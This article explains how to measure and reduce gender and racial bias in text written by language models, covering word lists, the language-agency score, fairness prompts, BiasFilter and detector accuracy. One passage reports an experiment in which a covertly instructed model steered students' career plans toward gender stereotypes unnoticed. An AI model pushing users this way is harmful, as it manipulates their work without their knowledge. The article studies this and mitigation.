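# Reducing social bias in AI-generated text with model rewriting and human review

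## What the pipeline does and what would show that it works

A combined pipeline is meant to reduce social bias in text written by a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT. The same model or another one flags, filters or rewrites biased passages, and people then check the result. Social bias means a systematic difference in how text portrays or treats people according to group, such as gender, race, religion or disability. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) traces it to historical and structural differences in power. It separates representational harm, such as stereotyping and derogatory language, from allocational harm, where a group loses out on jobs, loans or other resources. A reference letter can cause both if it stereotypes a candidate and she loses the job as a result.

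### One letter through the pipeline

In an invented example, a manager asks a model for a reference letter for Elena, an engineer who wants to lead a team. The draft contains the sentence "Although she has two small children, Elena is always cheerful and never misses a deadline." A detector, which is a model or classifier that labels text as biased or not, flags the sentence for treating motherhood as a handicap.

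The system can filter without changing the wording, either by discarding the letter or by generating five letters and keeping the least biased. It can also rewrite the letter, so that the model returns "Elena is cheerful and reliable, and she never misses a deadline." When a model revises its own earlier answer after an instruction or feedback, this is called self-correction. Software for the model's part of the work already exists. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), for example, presents a toolkit in which a fine-tuned language model detects, explains and rewrites biased passages.

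The last step is the human check, in which the manager reads the letter and approves, rejects or edits it. She may notice that the model added the word "reliable", or that a letter for someone who hopes to lead a team never mentions leadership. Any bias that remains when she signs the letter is called residual bias.

### Bias in one text and bias across many

The remark about Elena's children is text-level bias, because a reader can see it in a single letter. Set-level bias is visible only across many texts, for example when letters for women are less assertive on average than letters for men. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction, using the terms "instance" and "distributional" harm. Its example is the phrase "he was a doctor", which harms nobody by itself, but a model may do harm in aggregate if it makes doctors male more often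 than any other gender when nothing in the context calls for it.

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for reference letters for two 22-year-old students, Kelly (female) and Joseph (male). ChatGPT praised Kelly's interpersonal skills and teamwork and called her a "well-liked member" of the academic community, but it described Joseph as a "natural leader" and a role model. Both letters are favorable and neither contains a slur or a pitying phrase, so a reviewer who reads them separately has no reason to stop either one.

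The letters follow an old pattern in which writers describe women in communal terms (warm, helpful, cooperative) and men in agentic ones (assertive, leading, achieving). Earlier research that Wan and colleagues cite found that readers consider candidates described in agentic terms more hirable, and linked gendered wording in recommendation letters to better results for men applying to medical residencies.

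Even so, one pair of letters is weak evidence, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, and on another run Joseph might have been the well-liked one. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replayed chat prompts under different user names. They counted the pairs of answers that fit a stereotype and the pairs that reversed it, then took the difference so that chance variation would cancel out. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on random English prompts, and some differences, such as simpler language for one group, could be detected only across several thousand chats. The researchers warned that such biases could reinforce stereotypes "even if they are undetected by any single user".

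Deleting the obvious markers of gender from a text may not remove the gendered pattern. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency. People wrote these letters, so the evidence on generated text is indirect. The researchers masked the names, changed male words to their female counterparts and trained classifiers to guess the applicant's gender from the rest. Accuracy reached 68%, about the same as always guessing "male", since 69% of the letters concerned men. They therefore put more weight on a score that counts both genders equally, and they report that prediction stayed better than chance even after they removed the most telling words. Letters for women typically used words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", which would not make a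 reviewer pause.

People also don't reliably notice set-level bias in text they have helped to write. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 undergraduates write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The male and female versions of the biography differed only in the name and pronouns. One group of 42 worked with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, under a hidden instruction that steered it towards gender stereotypes. Their plans for women were much less agentic than their plans for men, and none of the 42 reported noticing anything unusual. Each had written only one plan and had nothing to compare it with.

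Of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues mapped, 13 measure distributional harm, which appears across many texts. A manager checking a letter looks at only one text, so a pipeline could satisfy every reviewer and still do badly on most of these benchmarks.

### Why generated text is biased, and the advice to review it

Language models learn from large crawls of the internet that developers have filtered only with basic rules. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, described how models learn the biases in this material and reproduce or amplify them. Banning a list of words does not solve the problem, because a biased sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words, and a ban also keeps the model from learning about topics related to the banned words. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, found more gender bias in biographies and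 professor reviews written by three models than in human-written ones. They report the same for reference letters, but they had no collection of human-written letters and instead used letters that a model had produced from detailed biographies as the comparison.

Later training can reduce the bias. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer, and found biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. When asked what 44:4 is, GPT-4o-mini before this training talked about infants to a user called Melissa and about chromosomes to one called Anthony. After the training, it told both users that the answer is 11.

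A prompt can bring the bias back. Hossain and colleagues scored essays by the share of sentences that were agentic. With a neutral instruction, their Llama model on its own produced a gap of 0.019 between essays about men and essays about women. The stereotyping instruction raised the gap to 0.343 in the same model.

*Bias of AI-generated content* by Fang, Che and colleagues (2024) gave early, plain advice to review generated text by hand. They collected 8,629 articles published by The New York Times and Reuters between December 2022 and April 2023, gave the headlines to seven models and compared the resulting articles with the originals. The models ranged from Grover and GPT-2, both from 2019, to ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, so the figures are out of date. All seven differed from the originals in their gendered and racial wording, the sentiment of their sentences and their topics. ChatGPT came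 closest on wording, but its balance of male and female words still differed from the original by an average of 15 percentage points per article. Some of that difference may be noise, because ChatGPT's articles were less than half as long as the originals and a short text has few gendered words to count.

Every model used a larger share of words about White people and a smaller share about Black people than the journalists had. The differences were about 2 percentage points each for ChatGPT, and 20 and 12 points for Grover. Fang and colleagues also told the models to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism. Only ChatGPT refused, and it did so 89% of the time. But of the articles it did write, 60% gave women's topics less room than the original, up from 26% without that instruction.

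They concluded that people should manually review generated text and fix problems such as bias before publishing it. They did not test whether this works, and their own measurements give some reason for doubt. Where the original article contained female words, ChatGPT's version had a smaller share of them in 57% of cases. They found this tilt by comparing about two thousand articles with their human-written counterparts, but an editor has only one article and no counterpart to compare it with.

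### What the people are there to do

Human checks serve at least four purposes. Reviewers can approve or reject a text before publication, edit it, label examples that developers use to train or test a detector, or score texts in an experiment so that researchers learn whether a method works. Only the first two affect what readers see.

Fang and colleagues advise using a check that can block text and an editor who can revise it. In Wan and Chang's study, two native English speakers relabelled sentences that a model had paraphrased to sound agentic or communal. Wan and Chang used the resulting 3,724 sentences to train and test a classifier, then used the classifier to measure agentic and communal language. At OpenAI, Eloundou and colleagues checked a model's ratings of stereotypes against ratings by crowd workers. The two sets of ratings agreed closely on gender and less well on race.

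Many papers described as "human validated" use people only as judges. In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite biased paragraphs in crime reporting by journalists, and they describe the rewriting as verified by human reviewers. Those reviewers were online raters, five to a paragraph, who scored the new version but could not block or correct it. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses "human validation" even more loosely, to mean that a single annotator from the author team checked items such as a list of gendered words.

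Papers often leave out the details that would let a reader tell these cases apart. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) searched the main computational-linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025 and found 1,891 papers, on all subjects, in which people assessed longer generated texts. They read 284 of them in full, and only around half included the assessment guidelines. By their counts, the share of papers on longer generated text that used human judges fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, while the use of models as judges appears to be growing. In the *UnBias-Plus* evaluation, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored the tool's work on 350 samples.

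### The comparison that would settle it

To test whether a combined pipeline works, researchers would need four versions of the same material: the raw text, the text after the model step alone, after the human step alone, and after both. The prompts should come in matched pairs that differ only in the group, so that letters for women and letters for men are comparable within each version. Raters then score each text for visible bias, and the researchers compare the groups' averages to find set-level bias.

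The raters should not know which arm a text comes from, because someone who has heard that a model "debiased" a letter may judge it more leniently. A related danger is anchoring, in which a suggestion people have already seen influences their own judgment. When Kuo and colleagues tested how well models detect bias, the raters saw each model's score and reasons while giving their own, so anchoring may account for some of the agreement between raters and models.

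Suppose that raters find visible bias in 40 of 100 raw letters and in 10 of 100 letters from the full pipeline. The combination looks like a success, but very different results in the other two arms would fit the same pair of numbers (all figures are invented):

| Biased letters, model step alone | Biased letters, human step alone | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | The reviewers add nothing to the model's work |
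| 30 | 10 | The model adds nothing to the reviewers' work |
| 20 | 20 | Each step removes bias that the other leaves |
| 5 | 30 | The reviewers put back some of the bias the model removed |

If a study omits both the rewriting-only and review-only arms, researchers cannot tell whether an organisation should pay for the reviewers, the rewriting or both. Without the raw arm, they cannot tell whether the pipeline reduced the number of biased letters from 40 to 10 or started with only 10. If they test the two steps only separately, they have to assume that the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains.

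The essay experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison groups can matter, although its students wrote with the model instead of reviewing its output. The model under the stereotyping instruction had a gap of 0.343 when it wrote alone, and students working with it had a gap of 0.242. Compared with the model alone, the students seem to have removed almost a third of the bias. But 40 other students wrote without AI and had a gap of 0.117. Compared with them, the model seems to have doubled the bias people already had. The gap for unaided students is only just statistically significant, but it is still a reason not to treat the human step as neutral.

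In other fields, people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. Without an AI-only arm, a study would have shown only the gain over people. The combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

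People and AI working together did worse at choosing between fixed options (a loss of 0.27) than at creating content (a gain of 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero). A reviewer who edits may therefore contribute more than one who only approves or rejects, but the experiments used tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices, which are very different from reading a letter for bias.

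Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, consider the average too pessimistic. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind it included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, though the evidence is tentative and correlational. The original average may still be more relevant to bias review, because a manager who signs off reference letters seldom finds out which of them were biased.

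## Choosing a measure of bias and taking a baseline

Before anyone flags or rewrites a letter, the organisation has to decide what counts as bias and measure it in the unaltered text as a baseline. A measure that misses a pattern in the original letters will also miss it in the rewritten ones, so a poor measure can make a pipeline look successful when it has not reduced the biases that matter.

### What the common measures catch and miss

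The easiest measure to use is a word list. A program counts words such as "leader" or "confident" in letters for men and letters for women and compares the totals. Anyone can inspect and repeat the count, but the list covers only the words its makers thought of. For example, "She took over a failing project and delivered it in six weeks" describes a highly agentic engineer but may not contain any listed words.

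Wan and Chang compared several measures on 373 test sentences from their collection of agentic and communal paraphrases. Word matching classified 46.65% of the sentences correctly. A general sentiment model, which rates text as positive or negative, scored 52.28%, and a classifier they trained on similar sentences scored 91.69%. Always answering "agentic" would have scored 53.35%, better than both word matching and the sentiment model. Word matching scored the same as a program that called every sentence communal (174 of 373 correct), probably because its word lists matched almost nothing and the program gave a default answer. The lists may work better on whole letters, which contain more words to match.

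Two recent studies used word lists on newer models and found no gap in agentic or communal words. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, had ChatGPT-5.0 write 30 pairs of letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery residencies. The prompts in each pair differed only in the pronouns and the name, Hannah or Eric. Agentic words made up 2.11% of the women's letters and 2.15% of the men's, and the shares of communal words were just as close. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) also reports no gap in German résumés from several families of models. Newer models may have lost the pattern, or the lists may miss it, and word counts alone don't show which.

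Mao and colleagues did find other differences: the letters for Hannah had more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication. But they compared 30 word categories and style scores, not counting two control categories, and at the usual threshold one or two of these would differ by chance. When they used the name "Alex" for everyone and varied only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared and a new one appeared, in "prosocial" words such as "dependable" and "loyal". They conclude that the letters differ systematically by gender, but a pattern that changes with the name is weak evidence for that. An organisation can avoid this problem by choosing its measure before it looks at any results.

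Sentiment scores suit text that can turn hostile and are less suited to reference letters, which are almost always warm. On a scale of emotional tone that runs to 99, the ChatGPT-5.0 letters averaged about 97 for both genders, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The sentiment model may also be biased. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) created male and female versions of 617 care records of older people in London. Rickman first ran three sentiment tools on these pairs and dropped one because it gave significantly different scores to texts that were identical except for gender.

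Even a sound sentiment score can suggest bias against the wrong group. In the same study, Gemma, a Google model from 2024, summarised the men's records more negatively than the women's. But the men's summaries also contained more about physical and mental health problems, while the women's more often played down their needs. Care services go to people according to need, so the summaries may disadvantage the women instead.

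A trained classifier works on whole sentences, so it can handle wording that no list anticipates, but its accuracy holds only for text that resembles its training data. Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences from their data and kept two labels, so the classifier has to label even a neutral sentence in a real letter, such as "She joined the firm in 2019", as agentic or communal. These errors add noise if they affect letters for men and women equally, and create a false gap if they don't. Running the classifier on texts that differ only in gender, as Rickman did with the sentiment tools, would reveal the worst cases.

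Question benchmarks test the model rather than the letters it writes. Each item in BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a widely used one, has a short scene, a question and a choice of answers. In an invented example, a man and a woman leave a job interview and the question is who was nervous. In the ambiguous form, the scene doesn't indicate who was nervous, so the right answer is "can't tell", and a model that regularly picks the woman is relying on a stereotype. The disambiguated form adds a sentence identifying who was nervous, to test whether the model follows the facts even when they contradict the stereotype.

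The format of the answers needs attention too. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026), which used a BBQ variant called Open-BBQ, first compared eight wordings of the answer instruction on 660 items to find one that rarely led to unusable answers. A good BBQ score is also only weak evidence that a model will write unbiased reference letters, so the baseline has to come from letters themselves. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) point out that BBQ and similar tests measure whether a model has learned stereotypes, but not whether it gives different advice to otherwise identical users. They asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, about salaries, raises and prices for Indian technology workers. When the prompts differed only in one detail, such as caste, religion or disability, the models' figures differed by 20.2% on average.

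Human raters can catch problems that no program checks for, such as a pitying tone, but researchers rarely compare the results between groups. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of AI-written teaching cases, mostly for medical students. Experts reviewed the cases in 56 of the studies, usually in panels of ten or fewer, but only four studies tested for bias statistically.

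### How the language-agency score works

Wan and Chang built their measure for set-level bias. They wrote 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. One prompt might be for a reference letter for Keisha, a 30-year-old Black female chef. The prompts cover two genders and four racial groups, with varying names, ages and occupations (or departments, for the professors). The three models date from late 2023 and early 2024: gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 (a version of ChatGPT), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama3-8B-Instruct.

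The classifier labels every sentence as agentic or communal. For each group, the researchers subtract the share of communal sentences from the share of agentic ones. In ChatGPT's biographies of men, 42.52% of sentences were agentic and 57.48% were communal, which gives a gap of −14.96 points. For women, the gap was −23.45 points. Both gaps are negative because most sentences were communal, and the gap for women was 8.49 points wider.

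The bias score is the variance of these gaps, which measures how far the groups lie from their common average:

score = sum of (group's gap − average gap)² ÷ (number of groups − 1)

With two groups, this measure is half the squared difference, so the biographies' score is 8.49² ÷ 2 = 36.0. The published score is 38.06, probably because it is an average over three runs. The same calculation gives 47.79 across the four racial groups and 66.31 across the eight combinations of race and gender. The overall score for ChatGPT's biographies is 50.72, the mean of 38.06, 47.79 and 66.31. A score of zero would mean that the model described all groups in equally agentic language.

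Because the formula squares the differences, a difference twice as large gives a score four times as high. Squaring also removes the sign, so the score does not show which group the text favors.

At baseline, all three models used more agentic language for men than for women in every type of text. Race and gender together produced the widest differences. In Llama 3's reviews, the gap was −40.07 for Black women and −5.22 for Asian men.

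Human writing provides a second baseline. In biographies written by people, the difference between men and women was 10.12 points, and only Mistral exceeded it, at 10.87. In professor reviews, the difference was 1.86 points for people and between 6.57 and 11.52 for the models, so the models exceed human writing mainly in the reviews. Measured bias depends on the task as well as the model. Llama 3 had the highest average score of the three models, yet Rickman found no gender differences when a Llama 3 model of the same size summarised care records.

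### What one average can hide

Wan and Chang then repeated the test with a fairness instruction at the end of each prompt, which told the model to "ensure that you display no biases in language agency across gender or race". This shows how an attempt to remove the bias affects the score, but it doesn't test rewriting or self-correction, because the instruction affects the first draft.

| Overall score, without → with the instruction | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
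|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 50.72 → 29.86 | 50.55 → 24.88 | 37.11 → 58.90 |
| Professor reviews | 24.58 → 37.55 | 49.36 → 79.40 | 92.94 → 14.06 |
| Reference letters | 27.91 → 39.10 | 37.53 → 66.91 | 40.39 → 29.11 |
| Average | 34.40 → 35.50 | 45.81 → 57.06 | 56.81 → 34.02 |

The average score hardly changed for ChatGPT, rose by a quarter for Mistral and fell by two fifths for Llama 3. Five of the nine combinations of model and text type got worse, including one for Llama 3, the model the instruction seemed to help. The published scores have no margins of error, and ChatGPT's small rise may be noise.

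ChatGPT's biographies look like a success, but the difference between men and women within each racial group tells another story:

| ChatGPT biographies | Men minus women, without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.22 | 1.16 |
| Black | 3.38 | 18.68 |
| Hispanic | 12.96 | 0.35 |
| Asian | 9.39 | 8.95 |

The share of agentic sentences rose from 37.23% to 41.27% for Black men and fell from 35.55% to 31.93% for Black women, so the gap between them grew more than fivefold. This is amplification, in which a debiasing step makes the original bias larger.

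The rise for Black men and the fall for Black women could not show up in the race score because they cancelled out, leaving the average for Black subjects almost unchanged. The score across all eight groups includes both changes, but it also fell, from 66.31 to 45.94, because the differences for White and Hispanic subjects nearly vanished. Black women alone account for about half of the remaining variance, as calculated from the published group averages.

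Some of the apparent progress also came from levelling down. With the instruction, ChatGPT described both men and women in more communal terms, as the gap fell from −14.96 to −20.55 for men and from −23.45 to −27.84 for women. Leaving leadership out of everyone's letter would not help Elena, who wants to lead a team.

In ChatGPT's professor reviews, the gender difference in agentic language reversed after debiasing. For White professors, it went from 5.56 in favour of men to 16.84 in favour of women. For Black professors, it went from 2.41 in favour of men to 9.91 in favour of women, and across all racial groups it went from 6.57 in favour of men to 5.13 in favour of women. This is called overshooting, when a debiasing step pushes the bias past zero in the opposite direction. The gender score ignores direction, so its fall from 22.25 to 15.50 counts as an improvement.

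The reference letters are the clearest example of why measuring only gender bias is not enough. ChatGPT's gender score for them fell from 43.56 to 3.15, which is close to perfect. But letters for Hispanic women had become 8.06 points more agentic than those for Hispanic men, while letters for Black and Asian women were still 7.01 and 11.15 points less agentic than those for men of the same race. These opposite differences largely cancel in the average. The race score also rose from 8.02 to 51.36, mostly because letters for Asian people had lost much of their agentic language.

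A baseline should therefore record the signed difference for every subgroup alongside any overall score. However, the 600 prompts for professor reviews leave only 75 texts per combination of race and gender in each run, and an organisation with fewer letters will see its subgroup results vary widely by chance.

Nair and colleagues also check whether the same groups come out ahead from one prompt to the next. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, had the largest differences on average (37.9%), but the order of the groups kept changing. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller differences (12.0%) and the most stable order. Consistency matters because even small differences, if steady, put the same people at a disadvantage each time, whereas large, erratic ones may be mostly noise.

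### Fairness instructions on newer models

Fairness instructions worked better in tests from 2025 and 2026, but most of these tests covered numbers and decisions instead of prose. Nair and colleagues added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to their requests for salary estimates. In English, the differences between groups shrank for seven of the nine models. For Sarvam 105B, they fell from 46.8% to 34.9%. DeepSeek V3.2 barely changed, and GLM 5.1 got worse. With prompts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, eight models improved and GLM 5.1 again got worse.

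Even when an instruction reduces bias, much of it can remain. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting and found that they scored women higher than equally qualified men. A mitigation prompt reduced the effect from 0.383 to 0.287 standard deviations for GPT-4o and from 0.310 to 0.242 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving about three quarters of it in each case. Because the bias favored women, a team that corrected for the usual bias against them without taking a baseline would have made it worse.

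The baseline prompts also need to resemble the ones people will use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), anti-bias instructions brought measured bias in hiring decisions close to zero under simple conditions. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the employer's name, interview rates differed by up to 15%, depending on the model, the context and the wording of the instruction.

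Published success rates probably overstate how well the method works. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found 24 studies up to July 2024. Seven of these tried to reduce bias, four of them through prompts. Six of the seven reported an improvement, but the reviewers warn that negative results are less likely to be published.

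For prose, the closest retest is the essay experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who used the Wan and Chang classifier on Llama 3.3 70B. Their neutral prompt told the model to base its career advice on a person's experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes, and the small gap they found was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but they did not run the model without such an instruction, so it is unclear whether the prompt removed a bias or the model had none to begin with.

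### Deciding what counts as unbiased

A measure also needs a target, the value that counts as unbiased. The language-agency score assumes equal treatment, so its target is zero difference between groups. When a model selects whom a text is about, the target could also be real-world prevalence, where each group appears as often as it does in reality. Or it could be deliberate diversity, where smaller groups appear more often than they do in reality so that readers encounter them at all.

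The same result can be a success or a failure depending on the target. Suppose that 70% of people with a certain disease are women and that a model makes the patient a woman in 90 of 100 teaching cases. A new prompt lowers the number to 50. If the target is an equal split, the prompt has removed the bias. If the target is the disease's actual 70%, the cases are as far off as before, with 20 too few women instead of 20 too many.

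The teaching cases that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed showed a similar problem. In one study, the initial prompts often led to highly stereotyped choices of the patients' race and ethnicity. Another approach, called self-prompting in the review, changed the mix of patients but did not bring it into line with real patterns of disease. A separate large analysis found that the cases departed substantially from real prevalence and often overrepresented stereotyped groups. Most of the 72 studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 models and only two used GPT-5, so the size of these problems may have changed, but choosing a target is still as difficult.

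Prevalence is an appealing baseline in medicine because students need a realistic sense of who gets which disease. But recorded prevalence partly reflects who received a diagnosis, and a student who sees a disease in only one group may overlook it in others. Deliberate diversity addresses this, and one study in the review suggests that including explicit criteria for inclusiveness in the prompt can help. However, deliberate diversity can also produce implausible patients, such as those whose names do not fit their stated ethnic background. *Position* (2026) reports a similar problem with image generators, where changes that DALL·E 3 and Gemini made to users' prompts for fairness led to ahistorical or incongruous pictures.

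In career advice, the same labour statistics can define either the target or the bias. Hossain and colleagues used American labour figures to label an occupation as female-stereotyped if women hold more than 60% of its jobs. When an essay recommended such an occupation to a woman, they counted it as a match with the stereotype. A team that aimed to reflect real-world prevalence would want many of these matches. Under the neutral prompt, the model recommended male-stereotyped occupations to 67.5% of the women and the same share of the men, which is equal treatment but very different from the pattern in the labour market.

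For reference letters, equal treatment is a better target than prevalence, because people already tend to describe women in less agentic terms and a model that wrote as they do would preserve the pattern. Matched prompts give both candidates the same record, so any consistent difference between their letters comes from the model.

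## Letting a model find and filter biased text

Once an organisation has chosen a measure and a target, it needs a detector that can judge one text at a time. The detector can be a small classifier trained for the task or a general language model with a prompt. The prompt determines which biases the model checks for. The pipeline's options for handling a flagged text depend on the form of the model's answer.

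### The prompt, the scale and the unit

In a study of crime reporting, Kuo and colleagues asked each model whether a paragraph was biased against a racial or religious group. The model also had to score the bias from 0 (none or negligible) to 2 (explicit prejudice), copy out the biased sentences, explain each one and suggest a fix. The researchers told it to ignore every bias unrelated to race. A paragraph that demeans women should therefore score 0, and a team checking reference letters for gender bias would need a different prompt.

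A yes-or-no answer is enough to decide whether to discard a text. Choosing the least biased of five candidates requires a finer scale, because several will often tie on a scale from 0 to 2. For rewriting, the copied sentences and explanations are more useful than the score because they show the next model what to change.

Kuo and colleagues split more than 30,000 articles into 552,883 paragraphs and scored each paragraph separately. Scoring short units shows where a problem is but misses anything that depends on the whole text. "Elena is always cheerful" is harmless on its own, and a reader needs the full letter to see that it praises nothing else about her. Scoring short units also produces more false alarms per text. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of fair sentences and its errors are independent, about a third of fair 20-sentence letters will contain at least one flag (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33).

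Discarding flagged texts is reasonable when there are plenty of others, as with practice cases for students. Elena's manager needs one specific letter, so if it is flagged, the manager must replace it with another draft or have it rewritten.

### Self-diagnosis

Schick and colleagues tested an early form of detection in 2021, which they called self-diagnosis. They put a generated sentence in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and looked at how likely the model was to continue with "Yes" or "No":

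score = probability of "Yes" ÷ (probability of "Yes" + probability of "No")

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, the score is 0.75. The sentence counts as a threat if the score is above a threshold, which the researchers set using separate examples.

The test covered six attributes, including threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The smallest model, a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. The largest GPT-2 averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, averaged 87.3%. But the test left out borderline cases, because it used only the 10,000 sentences most likely to show each attribute and the 10,000 least likely. The correct answers came from Perspective API, an automatic scorer whose toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings in an earlier study.

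Schick and colleagues also saw why detection alone does not solve the problem. A system could generate several texts and discard the biased ones, but this is inefficient and fails if the model constantly produces biased text. Suppose the detector is perfect and the system writes five independent letters. It will have no acceptable letter to choose if all five are biased. This happens 0.2% of the time if 30% of the model's letters are biased, and 59% of the time if 90% are.

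### BiasFilter: filtering during generation

*BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) filters text while a model is writing it, so that a biased opening can be dropped before the rest of the text builds on it. To build a scorer that could judge unfinished text, the researchers had five models respond to 6,000 prompts that mentioned people of a certain age, gender, race or religion. GPT-4 rated the bias in each response from 0 to 99, and the most and least biased responses to each prompt formed a pair. GPT-4 then rated the pairs again. The researchers kept those whose ratings differed by at least 15 points and had people verify them, which left 4,195 pairs.

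They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B to prefer the less biased response in each pair. The scorer compares this trained version with a reference version, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word):

score = sum of weight × log(probability in trained version ÷ probability in reference version)

A token raises the score if the trained version assigns it a higher probability than the reference version does. The weights shrink over the course of the text, so early tokens count most.

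In the main tests, the system wrote up to 512 tokens in segments of 128. At each step it sampled up to eight continuations, scored them, and kept the best four to extend in the next segment. The highest-scoring text at the end became the output. The method does not change the writing model, so it also works with commercial models such as GPT-4o.

One of the two benchmarks, CEB (Compositional Evaluation Benchmark), has 800 prompts, and GPT-4 again rated the bias from 0 to 99. These are the results for the half of the test in which models continued a text:

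| Bias score, without → with BiasFilter | Age | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0 → 10.8 | 15.8 → 9.3 | 18.3 → 12.4 | 14.0 → 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 → 14.3 | 10.4 → 6.7 | 13.9 → 12.1 | 11.6 → 8.4 |

The scores fell by about 30 to 40% for Llama 3 and by 13 to 36% for GPT-4o. In conversations, Llama 3 improved less, and its score for age fell only from 19.4 to 19.1.

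These gains are hard to interpret because GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training data and to grade the test, so the scorer may partly have learned which texts GPT-4 rates well. A separate classifier that rates how favorably a text portrays a group also showed improvement in most cases, which is somewhat reassuring. But GPT-4's instructions reserve scores from 0 to 39 for neutral, balanced content, so all the averages in the table were in the unbiased range before any filtering. The averages could have fallen because a few bad texts disappeared or because fair texts became slightly blander.

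The other benchmark, FairMT, has 900 multi-turn dialogues and counts how many end in a biased answer. GPT-4o improved on all six types of dialogue. In one type, which used jailbreak tricks, the share of biased answers fell from 41.8% to 20.6%. When the dialogue demanded a fixed answer format, the share fell only from 93.3% to 82.4%, and for a small Qwen model it rose from 97.6% to 100%. This is probably the problem Schick and colleagues described, in which the filter has no unbiased candidate to choose.

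### Why reported accuracy varies so much

In the crime-news study, the best detector, GPT-4o mini, matched the majority of five human raters on 92.5% of paragraphs. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three models could tell biased Wikipedia edits from neutral ones, and the best result was about 64%. Part of this difference comes from how common bias was in each test.

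If nearly all texts are unbiased, two judges who almost always answer "unbiased" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

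In a test of cognitive bias in news from *BAIT* (2026), two people checked 50 articles for appeals to follow the crowd. One found three such articles and the other found four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles, or 90%, but the agreement expected by chance was (3/50 × 4/50) + (47/50 × 46/50) = 0.87, so their kappa was only 0.23.

Kuo and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini matched the raters on 92.5% of paragraphs, with a kappa of 0.721. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 73% agreement, since (0.925 − 0.721) ÷ (1 − 0.721) = 0.73. If the raters and the model had used only two labels and flagged paragraphs at the same rate, each would have called about 84% of paragraphs unbiased (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), and a program that never flagged anything would have matched the raters on about 84%. Llama 3.1 8B also matched the raters on 92.5% of paragraphs, but its kappa was only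 0.664.

Half of the Wikipedia edits were biased, so chance agreement was 50% and an accuracy of 64% corresponds to a kappa of 0.28. That is far below 0.721, so the share of biased texts explains only part of the difference. Anchoring may also have raised the agreement in the crime-news study. The Wikipedia labels came from editors applying a specialised policy, often to small changes in wording. Giving the models the text of that policy made no significant difference. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), models had to pick the neutral one of three politically framed articles, and their kappa with people was between 0.40 and 0.47.

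The share of biased texts also determines how far a team can trust a flag. In the full collection of crime articles, only about 2% of paragraphs counted as biased. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of biased texts and correctly passes 90% of fair ones (invented figures, for 10,000 texts):

| | Half of the texts are biased | 2% of the texts are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Biased texts flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
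| Fair texts flagged | 500 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 16% |
| Accuracy of the detector | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 50% | 98% |

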